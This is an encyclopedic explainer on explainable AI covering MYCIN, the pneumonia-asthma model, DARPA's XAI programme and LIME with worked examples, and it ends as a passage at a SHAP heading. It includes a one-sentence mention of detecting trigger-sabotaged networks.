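# Explainable AI: machine-generated explanations of decisions and the demand that opaque systems justify themselves

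## Why a learned model cannot say why it decided

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the part of computer science that tries to explain why a computer system produced a particular output, such as the refusal of a loan or a warning on a scan. This is difficult because engineers now build such systems by writing a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs match a stock of past examples, instead of writing out the steps of the decision. The resulting numbers make up the model. Such a model can be very accurate even when nobody, including its makers, can follow how it gets from input to output, and it is then called opaque. A readable model, usually called an "interpretable model" in the research literature, is one that a person can follow all the way through.

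People have wanted machines to explain their conclusions since the 1970s. The need became pressing around 2015, when deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was spreading from research into products, and the US military and European lawmakers began to ask for explanations.

### What the weights contain

A neural network consists of small units of arithmetic arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function to the next layer. For inputs x1 to xn, its output is s(w1x1 + … + wnxn + b), where the weights w and the constant b belong to that unit and s is a fixed curve, such as one that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The first layer receives the information the model uses about a case, called its features, such as an applicant's income or a patch of an image.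 The last layer produces the answer.

Training begins with arbitrary weights. The computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the known right answer. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights to match, and repeats the process with the next example. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, likened the result to a box with millions of knobs, according to Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* (2017).

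The owner of a network can print out every one of these weights, but the printout doesn't explain why the network made a decision. One reason is the number of weights. AlexNet, a well-known network for sorting photographs, has over 60 million, and the computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) that understanding the network would mean having some understanding of all of them. Another reason is that a network, unlike a database that keeps each fact at an address, spreads what it has learned over many weights. Each weight also plays a part in many different cases, so usually no single number stands for "has missed payments" or "is a dog". One could still write out all the arithmetic behind a single decision. That record would be true and complete, but Alan Fern of Oregon State University described it to Scientific American as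 "completely uninterpretable to a human". Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan wants to know which few facts mattered and whether different facts would have changed the result.

Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1991 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes how he drove a Humvee while a small neural network learned to copy his steering from camera images. When the network was steering, the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He had to experiment on the network from the outside to learn why. After testing its responses to many different images, he discovered that it had been steering by the grass at the roadside, which it could not do at the bridge.

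Complexity is only one reason why people cannot follow a system. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes it from secrecy and lack of training. A company or state agency may keep a system secret to protect a trade advantage or stop people from gaming it, and the people concerned may be unable to read the code and statistics even when they are disclosed. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and teaching or a good interpreter deals with lack of training, but neither makes a network with 60 million weights much easier to follow. In practice, these causes combine. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built a neural network for a large insurance company and could not explain it to the client, who had no training in machine learning, though according to Nautilus such training might not have helped. He also offered a less accurate model made of rules, and the insurer chose it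 even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to its business.

### MYCIN and its rules

Researchers usually built the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s from if-then rules, which they wrote after questioning specialists. MYCIN, begun at Stanford in 1972, gave advice on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It worked backwards from a goal. To establish C, it looked for a rule of the form "if B, then C", then for a rule that would establish B, and so on until it reached something it had to ask the doctor. The doctor could respond by typing WHY, and the program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of rules, towards the original goal. MYCIN's builders thought this ability was essential to the program's chances of success. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and laypeople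 alike are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

These traces showed the actual rules that had produced the advice, which later methods struggle to match. But when William Clancey, one of the builders, tried to use them for teaching, they helped students surprisingly little. In one of his examples, the program could cite a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, but it couldn't give the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing teeth and permanently stains them, because nobody had put that in. A doctor needs to know that reason to judge when to break the rule, such as when no other drug will save the child.

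Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* divides the knowledge missing from Mycin's rules into three kinds. Roughly, structural knowledge covers how diseases and findings group together, strategic knowledge covers why the program asks its questions in a certain order, and support knowledge covers the medical facts that justify each rule. In a later memoir, Clancey recalled that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He had come to think it would have been more accurate to name the doctors whose knowledge the rules represented.

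The trace gave the student an explanation, meaning a statement of what caused the output, but not a justification, which would show that the output was right. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) describes a fuller account as one that grounds a decision in a "domain model" of the causal relationships in the field and in "domain principles", the practical know-how.

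An explanation can be true without justifying the answer, even when the answer is correct. Nautilus reported that Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech trained a network to answer questions about photographs while looking at one small patch at a time. It did about as well as the best humans. When asked whether a window had drapes, the network went to the bottom of the picture instead of looking for a window, and stopped if it found a bed, apparently because the windows with drapes in its training photographs tended to be in bedrooms. The bed explains the network's answer but gives no reason to believe it.

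Batra's group had to find this out by tracking where the network looked. Every explanation of an opaque model is likewise post hoc, meaning that a person or another program produces it after the decision. It can therefore misdescribe how the model decided. Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what the model relied on, from its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a human reader. If a second program had outlined the window to explain the answer about drapes, most people would have found the explanation plausible, but it would have been unfaithful.

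People also give explanations that leave out how they decided. Ernest Davis of New York University told Communications of the ACM that a person who cites pointy ears and a tail has not really explained how he or she recognized a cat. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who builds readable models for medicine and criminal sentencing, said in Nautilus that a complex model admits many explanations, and asked, "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?" Researchers can be vague about readable models too. Lipton (2018) complains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers want interpretability for different and sometimes unrelated reasons, and that many declare their models interpretable without further argument.

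### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a large American project of the mid-1990s. Its aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

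A less accurate program, which learned if-then rules from the same records, then produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Even a non-expert could question this. The project's doctors, who regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital and often directly to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, but using it to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that lowered their risk.

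The team gave up the networks and continued with logistic regression because they worried about what else the networks might have learned. The asthma pattern itself was fixable in both. Logistic regression had learned it too, but it could be corrected by changing one weight, and there were also ways to repair the networks. But pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, may also have received quick and aggressive care. A network would then rate them as safe to send home, and there would be no readable rule in which someone could spot the error.

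Retellings have slightly exaggerated the story. In Nautilus, the rule "instructed doctors to send home" asthmatics, but the original rule stated only that they had a lower risk. The networks never went into use, so no patient was harmed. Nobody found the asthma pattern inside a network, but the team reasonably inferred that the networks had learned it, since weaker methods had learned it from the data.

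Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, and trained a readable model on it. The model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f1(x1) + … + f46(x46) + ten terms of the form fij(xi, xj)

where p is the probability of death and b a baseline. Each single-feature f is a graph, learned from the data, that shows how much a given age or temperature adds to the risk or takes off it. The ten extra terms cover pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view them as heat maps. All the contributions simply add up. For a patient whose risk is otherwise one in ten, a term that adds 1 to the total multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7 and brings the risk to some 23 per cent. Nobody needs a post-hoc explanation here, because the graphs are the model. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression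 and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The differences are small, but on this problem readability cost nothing.

The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. Early and vigorous care is again the likely reason. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that the records contained no values between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero. An expert who disagrees with a graph can delete it or redraw it. Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data rather than editing its graph, presumably because features that go along with asthma would then carry part of its effect without anyone seeing it.

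The accuracy figures could not have revealed this, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. The asthmatics among them had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so a model scored well by mistakenly rating them as low risk. Correcting the asthma graph should, if anything, slightly lower the measured accuracy.

Still, the readable model did not show why asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors had to explain that the cause was intensive care. Caruana and colleagues warn that it is tempting to read the model's graphs as causal, but the model rests on correlation. The graph also could not show whether the asthma term was a fault, because that depends on the model's use. Caruana points out that the term is right for an insurer deciding how much money to set aside, because it improves the forecast. For deciding whom to admit, the term is wrong,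 and relying on it is unjustified even though the explanation is the same.

The same paper applies the method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, but shows only the six terms that weigh most for each of three patients. Every term can be inspected, but a doctor probably wouldn't read them all.

### Who was asking in 2016 and 2017

By then hospitals had far more opaque models to consider. In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a network on the records of about 700,000 patients of Mount Sinai in New York. Each record had 41,072 possible entries, covering diagnoses, drugs, tests and topics in doctors' notes. The network learned to restore entries that the researchers had blanked out at random, and in doing so it learned to summarize each patient in 500 numbers. For each of 78 diseases, a separate random forest of 100 trees then used those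 numbers to estimate the probability that the patient would develop the disease within a year. None of the 500 numbers has a medical name, so even a perfect account of how the forests used them would contain nothing a doctor recognizes.

The predictions for schizophrenia were among the best, which puzzled the team's leader, Joel Dudley, because physicians find its onset notoriously hard to predict. "We can build these models," he said in *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight 2017), "but we don't know how they work." Doctors, as Knight presents them, wanted a rationale that would reassure them about a prediction and justify decisions such as a change of drugs. Dudley was less insistent. He told Scientific American that many drugs are black boxes too, and that he could accept an opaque model if clinical trials showed it to be safe. London similarly argues that doctors often have to rely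 on results they can verify but not explain. This is a serious reply, and a trial tests a model much better than old records do. A trial would have exposed the asthma error, but only after some asthmatics had gone home, which is why the pneumonia team would not run one with the networks.

Engineers wanted to know when a system would fail. Knight opens with an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia that had learned to drive by watching a person. If it one day hit a tree or sat still at a green light, its designers might not be able to find out why. To help engineers, an explanation has to be faithful to how the system made its decision, and whether it convinces a layperson matters little.

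In the military and the intelligence services, the person who receives a model's advice often has to defend it to somebody else. Jason Matheny of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used to ask analysts whether they would use a model that forecast events such as weapons tests. He told Scientific American that they would if they could explain it to a decision maker such as the secretary of defense. David Gunning, who ran the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Knight that analysts also need help because such systems raise many false alarms and they have to decide which alarms to take seriously.

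Kuang (2017) wrote in the New York Times Magazine article *Can AI Be Taught to Explain Itself?* that from 2018 a European law would require any decision by a machine to be "readily explainable". According to Kuang, fines could cost large companies billions, but the law did not define a satisfying explanation. Some months earlier, Knight had written only that the European Union "may require" explanations.

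Customers who were refused had the clearest claim to an explanation. The Cambridge researcher Zoubin Ghahramani noted in Scientific American that in many countries a bank must by law say why it denied a loan, and a deep network might not be able to supply the reason. Applicants can use a reason only if it is true of the model and names a fact they can check, dispute or change. The bank may also have commercial grounds for keeping the model secret, even if its own staff can understand it.

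## DARPA's programme to make military AI explain itself, 2016 to 2021

David Gunning traced DARPA's explainable-AI programme to a conversation with an intelligence analyst. Software was sending her recommendations drawn from large collections of data. He told Hutson, in *Don't Fear The Black Box*, that "she has to put her name on them", but she did not understand the reasons for them well enough to be comfortable doing so. DARPA drew up the programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the software toolkit that came out of it. The agency invited proposals in August 2016 and funded the work from May 2017 to 2021, with a budget of $75 million. Defense One's *New project wants AI to explain itself* linked the programme to the Pentagon's plans to team soldiers with autonomous machines, which depended on the soldiers trusting the machines.

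### The questions and the two test areas

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at a briefing for bidders, lists the questions a user has about a learned system. Two concern a single decision, "Why did you do that?" and why the system didn't choose something else. Others concern the system as a whole, including when it succeeds, when it fails and "When can I trust you?" Bidders didn't have to address the last question, how to correct an error, but Gunning offered "extra credit" for it. By a user he meant someone who relies on the system at work, such as an analyst, rather than an engineer who builds it.

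Bidders could work in either or both of two test areas, data analysis and autonomy. In data analysis, a system searches video and other records for events of interest. It might flag a scene as two trucks being loaded, and the analyst then decides whether to pursue this or dismiss it as a false alarm. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone or other vehicle on missions. The vehicle has learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The operator reviews the explanation after the mission and uses it to decide which tasks to hand over next time, so it may keep a mistake from being repeated but can't prevent it the first time. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency chose these areas because they paired two important kinds of machine learning with two military needs, intelligence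 analysis and autonomous systems.

### Three strategies and a chart

DARPA expected explanations to come from three kinds of research. In one, which it called deep explanation, researchers alter a neural network or its training so that people can name some of what it has learned, or they add a part that produces explanations. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, for example, matched single units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe how the system could then identify something as a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars". It could also highlight parts of the picture, show similar cases from its training data and give reasons against the answers it had rejected. Dhruv Batra, whose group had found that a network was looking for beds instead of drapes, worked on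 this project. Another team, at Berkeley, trained networks to write their reasons in English.

Researchers following the interpretable-models strategy avoid opaque networks where they can and build readable models from the start. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of models that combine logic with probability. The family includes decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. The team used its models to recognize what people were doing in cooking videos, and users could explore the model, correct it and add their own background knowledge.

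In model induction, researchers experiment on an opaque model without changing it, then use the results to infer a simpler model that imitates it, called a surrogate. DARPA's example from existing research was LIME, a method published in 2016 for observing how a model's outputs respond to its inputs. Charles River Analytics, a company in the programme, also examined the network's internal workings. Its researchers looked for the way a network represented concepts that a user had defined, then systematically included or removed each concept and recorded the effect on the output. They built a causal model from these effects and turned it into a narrative for the user. They tested the method on a network that detects pedestrians and another that plays the Atari game Amidar. Such experiments can show what causes a network's output, which correlations between inputs and outputs can't. But the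 explanation describes the surrogate, so it is accurate about the original network only to the extent that the surrogate imitates it well.

Gunning presented all three strategies on a chart that became one of the best-known pictures in the field. The vertical axis showed how accurate a method's predictions were, and the horizontal axis showed how explainable the method was. Deep learning was at the top left, very accurate and hard to explain, and decision trees were at the bottom right. Random forests and other methods lay between them, roughly along a downward-sloping line. The programme aimed to make the methods more explainable without losing much accuracy.

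DARPA labelled the chart "notional", meaning that it illustrated an idea and did not plot measurements. Nobody had a scale for measuring how explainable the methods were. Gunning and Aha wrote cautiously that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between performance and explainability. Caruana's readable pneumonia model was already a counterexample, and critics later attacked the assumption of a general trade-off. When DARPA's Matt Turek reviewed the programme in 2021, he added its new techniques to the chart and kept the label "notional".

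### How the evaluation was meant to work

Eleven teams, each with specialists in machine learning and interface design, built systems. Three teams worked in both test areas, three only in autonomy and five only in data analysis. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. William Clancey, who had found MYCIN's rules hard to teach from, co-wrote one of the team's essays. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator, and David Aha led its work.

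The psychologists supplied a model in which a good explanation improves the user's mental model, or understanding of how the system works. This should help the user do the task better and learn when to rely on the system and when to doubt it. Any of these steps can fail on its own, so the evaluators measured each separately. They checked explanations against quality criteria and asked users how satisfied they were. They also tested whether users could predict what the system would do in a new situation, how well users performed their task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times. Gunning and Aha thought no automatic score could replace these experiments, because an explanation is effective only if it helps a person.

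The plan had four experimental conditions:

- People use the new system with its explanations switched off.
- People use the same system with an explanation for every decision.
- People get only part of each explanation.
- People use a standard system of the best available kind that cannot explain itself.

This design is sensible. Switching the explanations on and off in one system isolates their effect, and leaving parts out can show which parts matter. The comparison with a standard system is needed because a team might lose a lot of accuracy in making its system explainable. Users could then be worse off than with the standard system, even if the explanations help them.

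### What the user studies found

Turek's *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making* reports that the teams had tested their systems on about 12,700 people by 2021. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that didn't. This is the least informative of the findings, because people can like a plausible explanation even if it misrepresents how the system decided or doesn't help them. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. They were more useful when the system was wrong, especially in unusual cases, though later user studies found that explanations can also lead people to accept wrong advice. The effort of interpreting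 an explanation could also make people perform worse, so an analyst with hundreds of alerts to check may be better off without explanations for the easy ones. Turek gives these as general lessons without saying how large the effects were. The teams used very different systems and tasks, so the total of 12,700 makes the evidence look more uniform than it is.

One study shows why the evaluators were right to separate understanding from performance. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a system that detects a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, on X-rays. To explain the system's answer, the researchers' software chose examples from its training data that would teach the user how it decides. Radiologists then predicted the system's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. They had learned how the system behaves, which helps in deciding when to trust it, but patients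 need a correct diagnosis.

The programme's clearest gains in accuracy came from Guided Zoom, a method developed by Berkeley's team that uses explanations without needing a person to read them. It finds the parts of an image that led a network to its answer, then compares them with the evidence the network used for the same kind of object in training. If the network labels a plane as one model of aircraft but relied on the wrong parts of the image for that model, Guided Zoom can change the answer. The method raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on pictures of birds, from 86.9 to 88.3 per cent on dogs and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. That removes between a tenth and a sixth of the errors, a useful improvement on classes that look very similar. The result also conflicts with the chart, because work on explanation made the network more accurate.

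Another group, at Carnegie Mellon, used explanation tools to find networks that someone had sabotaged during training so that a hidden trigger would make them fail. As of September 2020, a person using such a tool did better than the automatic detectors alone.

### The after-action review experiment

Oregon State University's team examined what users do with an explanation in more depth than the slides on the whole programme do. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how two earlier studies led the team to that process. In one, 124 people watched a program make 14 decisions in a simple tank game. Some got no explanation. Others saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the program's decisions, or bars showing the predicted rewards for each action, or both. Only the people who saw both described the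 program's reasoning significantly better than those who got no explanation. People in every group predicted the program's next move well at some decisions and badly at others, and showed no sign of improving with practice.

The researchers suspected that the program was hard to understand because it had no coherent model of the game. They built a program that plans ahead by predicting how the game will develop, and compared it with one that doesn't. Eleven students studied each program. Those with the planning program made 48 comments about its reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. But the students also had to invent a method for working through the explanations, which took much of their energy.

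The US Army had such a method in the after-action review, which it has used since the mid-1970s. A facilitator takes soldiers through what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen, why, and what they should learn from it. The Oregon State team adapted this into a procedure for judging a program's decisions one by one. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, then tested whether the procedure helps people find faults in a program's reasoning.

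The researchers recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. They assigned people by coin flip, 33 to the group with the review procedure and 32 to the group without it. In two-hour sessions over Zoom, the participants watched a recorded game of a modified StarCraft II, in which two programs buy troops and send them along two lanes to attack each other's bases. The researchers told the participants in advance that one program would lose and asked them to find the problems in its decisions.

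At each turn this program ranks its possible moves and keeps the best 20. It considers the opponent's ten most promising replies and predicts the state of the game after each combination. It then looks one round further ahead with fewer moves, estimates its chance of winning from each position, and picks the move that holds up best against strong replies. The tree of all these predictions is a complete and faithful record of how the program chose. It is too big to take in, so the participants saw five of the 20 moves, with the predictions that followed from each. Neural networks make the predictions, and the tree doesn't show why they predict what they do.

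The visible part of the tree contained ten faults, five at each of two turns. Half were impossible predictions. In one, the program predicted two new immortals, a type of fighter, although it recorded only one building that makes them and a building can make only one per round. The other half were wrong estimates of the outcome. For example, the program gave one move a better than 99 per cent chance of winning and a nearly identical move 0.1 per cent. All ten were based on faults that had arisen in training, but the researchers exaggerated some after finding in trial runs that people rarely noticed them.

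Everyone predicted the program's next move, watched what it did and then searched the same tree for problems. The comparison group had to say what the program had done, and could search however they liked. The review group also had to say why they thought it had done this and what they would change. They answered these questions again for each problem they marked, could label the problem, and had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

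The review group reported an average of 13.2 problems each, against 6.3 in the comparison group. They found 23 per cent of the ten faults, against 8 per cent, or roughly three times as many. Their reports were also more often correct, with 18 per cent pointing to one of the ten faults, against 12 per cent, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. Every fault was found by more people in the review group, including one that nobody in the comparison group found. Khanna and colleagues write that the review made people almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities.

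This is good evidence that a procedure helps people use an explanation, but it is less clear which part of the procedure helped. The review group spent significantly more time on the task, although they did not report a significantly higher workload, and some of their success may be due to the extra time and to having to search every row they opened. People who labelled problems with concepts from the game, from arithmetic or from AI tended to find more faults, but better players may also write better labels. Since both groups saw the same tree, the experiment could not measure how much the tree itself helped.

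Even with the review, people missed over three quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had enlarged some of them and selected a part of the tree that contained them all. Khanna and colleagues attributed this partly to the two-hour limit. An officer deciding whether to let a program run a real mission might have more time, but would have to search a much larger tree without knowing whether it contained any faults. A later Penn State project, *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation* (2024 to 2026), set out to extend the review to a simulated battlefield from the Army's research laboratory.

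### What DARPA dropped and what it never measured

Two parts of the original plan had disappeared by 2019. In 2016 Gunning wanted the Naval Research Laboratory to set common test problems for the second phase, which he called "Comparative Evaluations", and even imagined an open international competition. He also wanted the psychologists to turn their theory into a computational model, a program that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) still listed both. In the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, the second phase had become "Government Evaluations", on problems that the developers and the evaluator chose together. The psychologists were to deliver a final model of explanation, but the schedule did not mention software.

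With the common problems gone, one team tested its explanations on X-rays and another on StarCraft, so nobody could say whether deep explanation, readable models or model induction worked best for a given user. A developer would need that comparison to choose between them. Without a computational model, researchers also could not screen explanations in advance, so every new design needed its own experiment with people.

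The programme's evaluators measured whether users understood a system, trusted it appropriately and performed better with it. They did not study who would have to answer if someone came to harm, or whether an explanation would help anyone hold that person to account. Some of the press had expected the programme to address accountability, and one headline in Gunning's 2017 update described "DARPA's mission to make an accountable AI". Turek lists commanders and regulators among the people who need explanations, because they have to justify actions or check that decisions can be defended. A good explanation might help the analyst who prompted the programme decide which recommendations to sign. But if she signed a bad one and people died, it would still be unclear whether she, her superiors or the company that built the software was to blame.

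### The toolkit

DARPA planned for the programme's final product to be a library of software that others could use to build explainable systems. Kitware, a software company that had been part of Berkeley's team, put together the Explainable AI Toolkit, which began as a searchable collection of the programme's methods. *Xaitk-Saliency* (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, 2023) describes the part that Kitware developed into a working package. The package makes saliency maps for images by covering parts of a picture, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. It works with any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

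In one example, two networks found people and vehicles in aerial photographs with similar success, but saliency maps suggested that one recognized pedestrians mainly by the head and feet and the other by the torso. Hu and colleagues hope that such differences will reveal when a model has learned the wrong thing, such as an aircraft's shadow instead of the aircraft. They leave open whether the quality of a map predicts how well a model performs on new data, and they warn that the maps can mislead and may not faithfully reflect the model. DARPA had set out to help analysts and drone operators, but its most durable software is intended for data scientists and researchers, who test such systems before anyone else uses them.

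The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which was assembling software for testing AI across the armed forces, became a permanent customer for the toolkit. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) lists it among the office's tools. In November of that year, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on it and on a second toolkit, which tests how well models handle poor images. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes both as focused on computer vision, so the office's version covers only a small part of what the eleven teams had tried. The company is developing a separate toolkit for generative AI, according to its *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance*.

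## Explaining one decision by its inputs

LIME, DARPA's example of model induction, is one of three general methods from 2016 and 2017 that spread far beyond the programme. The other two are SHAP, which divides a model's output among its features, and the counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. All three use altered versions of a case and the model's outputs for them, so nobody has to read the weights. LIME and SHAP both give each feature a number for its share in the output, called a feature attribution.

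In a simple invented example, a bank's model scores every loan applicant, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50. Only a low income or a late payment on the applicant's record lowers the score.

| | No late payment | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 80 | 60 |
| Low income | 70 | 20 |

The applicant has both and scores 20, so the bank refuses her. A low income alone costs 10 points and a late payment alone costs 20, but together they cost 60. One can write the scores as

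score = 80 − 10·I − 20·L − 30·I·L

where I is 1 for a low income and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 for a late payment and 0 otherwise. With a real opaque model nobody would have such a formula. It is useful here because of its last term, the extra 30 points that an applicant loses only when both factors are present. Do those 30 points belong to the income or to the late payment? Nothing in the model settles that, and most of the disagreement between the methods comes from how they divide them.

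### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model may be far too complicated to summarize as a whole and still behave simply close to one case, much as a winding coastline looks straight over a few metres. LIME therefore fits its surrogate only to the neighbourhood of a single case. It works in five steps:

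1. Describe the case by items that a person can understand and that can be on or off. For a text these are words, and for a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. The model itself may use quite different features.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off a random selection of items, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
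4. Give each copy a weight according to how near it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies z, f is the opaque model, π(z) is the weight of a copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums as surrogates and allowed at most a fixed number of items, such as ten words. For the weight they used π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and the width σ sets how quickly the weights fall off. The coefficients of the fitted sum are the explanation.

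The loan applicant has only four possible copies, including the original, so there is no need to sample. Switching an item off means giving her a normal income or deleting the late payment. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting sum is

g = 87.5 − 25·I − 35·L

and the explanation attributes −25 to her income and −35 to the late payment. But this surrogate predicts 27.5 for the applicant, when the model gave her 20. A plain sum has no joint term, so it cannot match all four scores, and the fit spreads the error evenly among them.

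Equal weights rather defeat the purpose of a local explanation. Suppose instead that the applicant gets weight 1, each case with one factor gets 0.5, and the case with neither gets 0.25. (LIME's formula produces these weights when σ is about 1.2 and D is straight-line distance.) The best fit now gives −30 for income and −40 for the late payment, and it predicts 23.3 for the applicant, which is closer to her actual score. As the neighbourhood narrows further, the two effects approach −40 and −50. She would gain 40 points by removing only the income factor and 50 by removing only the late payment. These gains add up to 90, although removing both factors would gain her only 60.

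This happens because a narrow neighbourhood mostly contains people who still have the other factor. LIME then attributes nearly all of the extra 30 points to each factor, whereas with equal weights it attributes half to each. The bank's model and the applicant's record stay the same, but whoever runs LIME can move income's share from 25 points to almost 40 just by choosing σ.

A real case has too many possible altered copies to test them all, so LIME uses a sample, typically of thousands. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image classification by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. They considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but according to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on how companies govern explanations, later work showed that two runs on the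 same prediction can give qualitatively different explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can explain this, because the colour is everywhere. And if the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will describe it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing this to the user. This is good advice, because a loan officer who sees that the explanation predicts 27.5 for a customer who scored 20 at least knows that it leaves something out.

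The LIME paper describes a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It got 94 per cent of its test messages right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those came from the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects that the researchers had collected separately, the model was right only 57.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the original test, at 88.6 per cent, but reached 69 per cent on the web pages.

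As with the asthma patients, the test data had the same fault as the training data, so the worse model scored higher on accuracy, but here a post-hoc explanation exposed the fault. The researchers then showed explanations to online workers who knew nothing about machine learning and asked them to pick out words the model should not use. After three rounds, the retrained models did much better on the web pages. The rounds took each chain of workers about 11 minutes in total.

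### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known experiment with LIME tested whether people could spot a fault that the researchers had planted in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the two animals apart, using features that an early layer of the Inception network computes from a picture. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

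The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the model's answers, eight of which were right. In the other two, the model had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the model to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the students saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had counted towards the answer, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the replies and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

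| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, and it shows that an explanation can reveal a fault that more than half of a trained audience had missed because the model gave eight correct answers out of ten. But the experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, particularly after being asked how the model worked. The fault was also very easy to see, since one patch of white background accounted for it entirely. And because the researchers tested only a bad model, they could not find out whether the explanations helped students tell good models from bad ones or just made them more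 suspicious.

### Shapley values and SHAP

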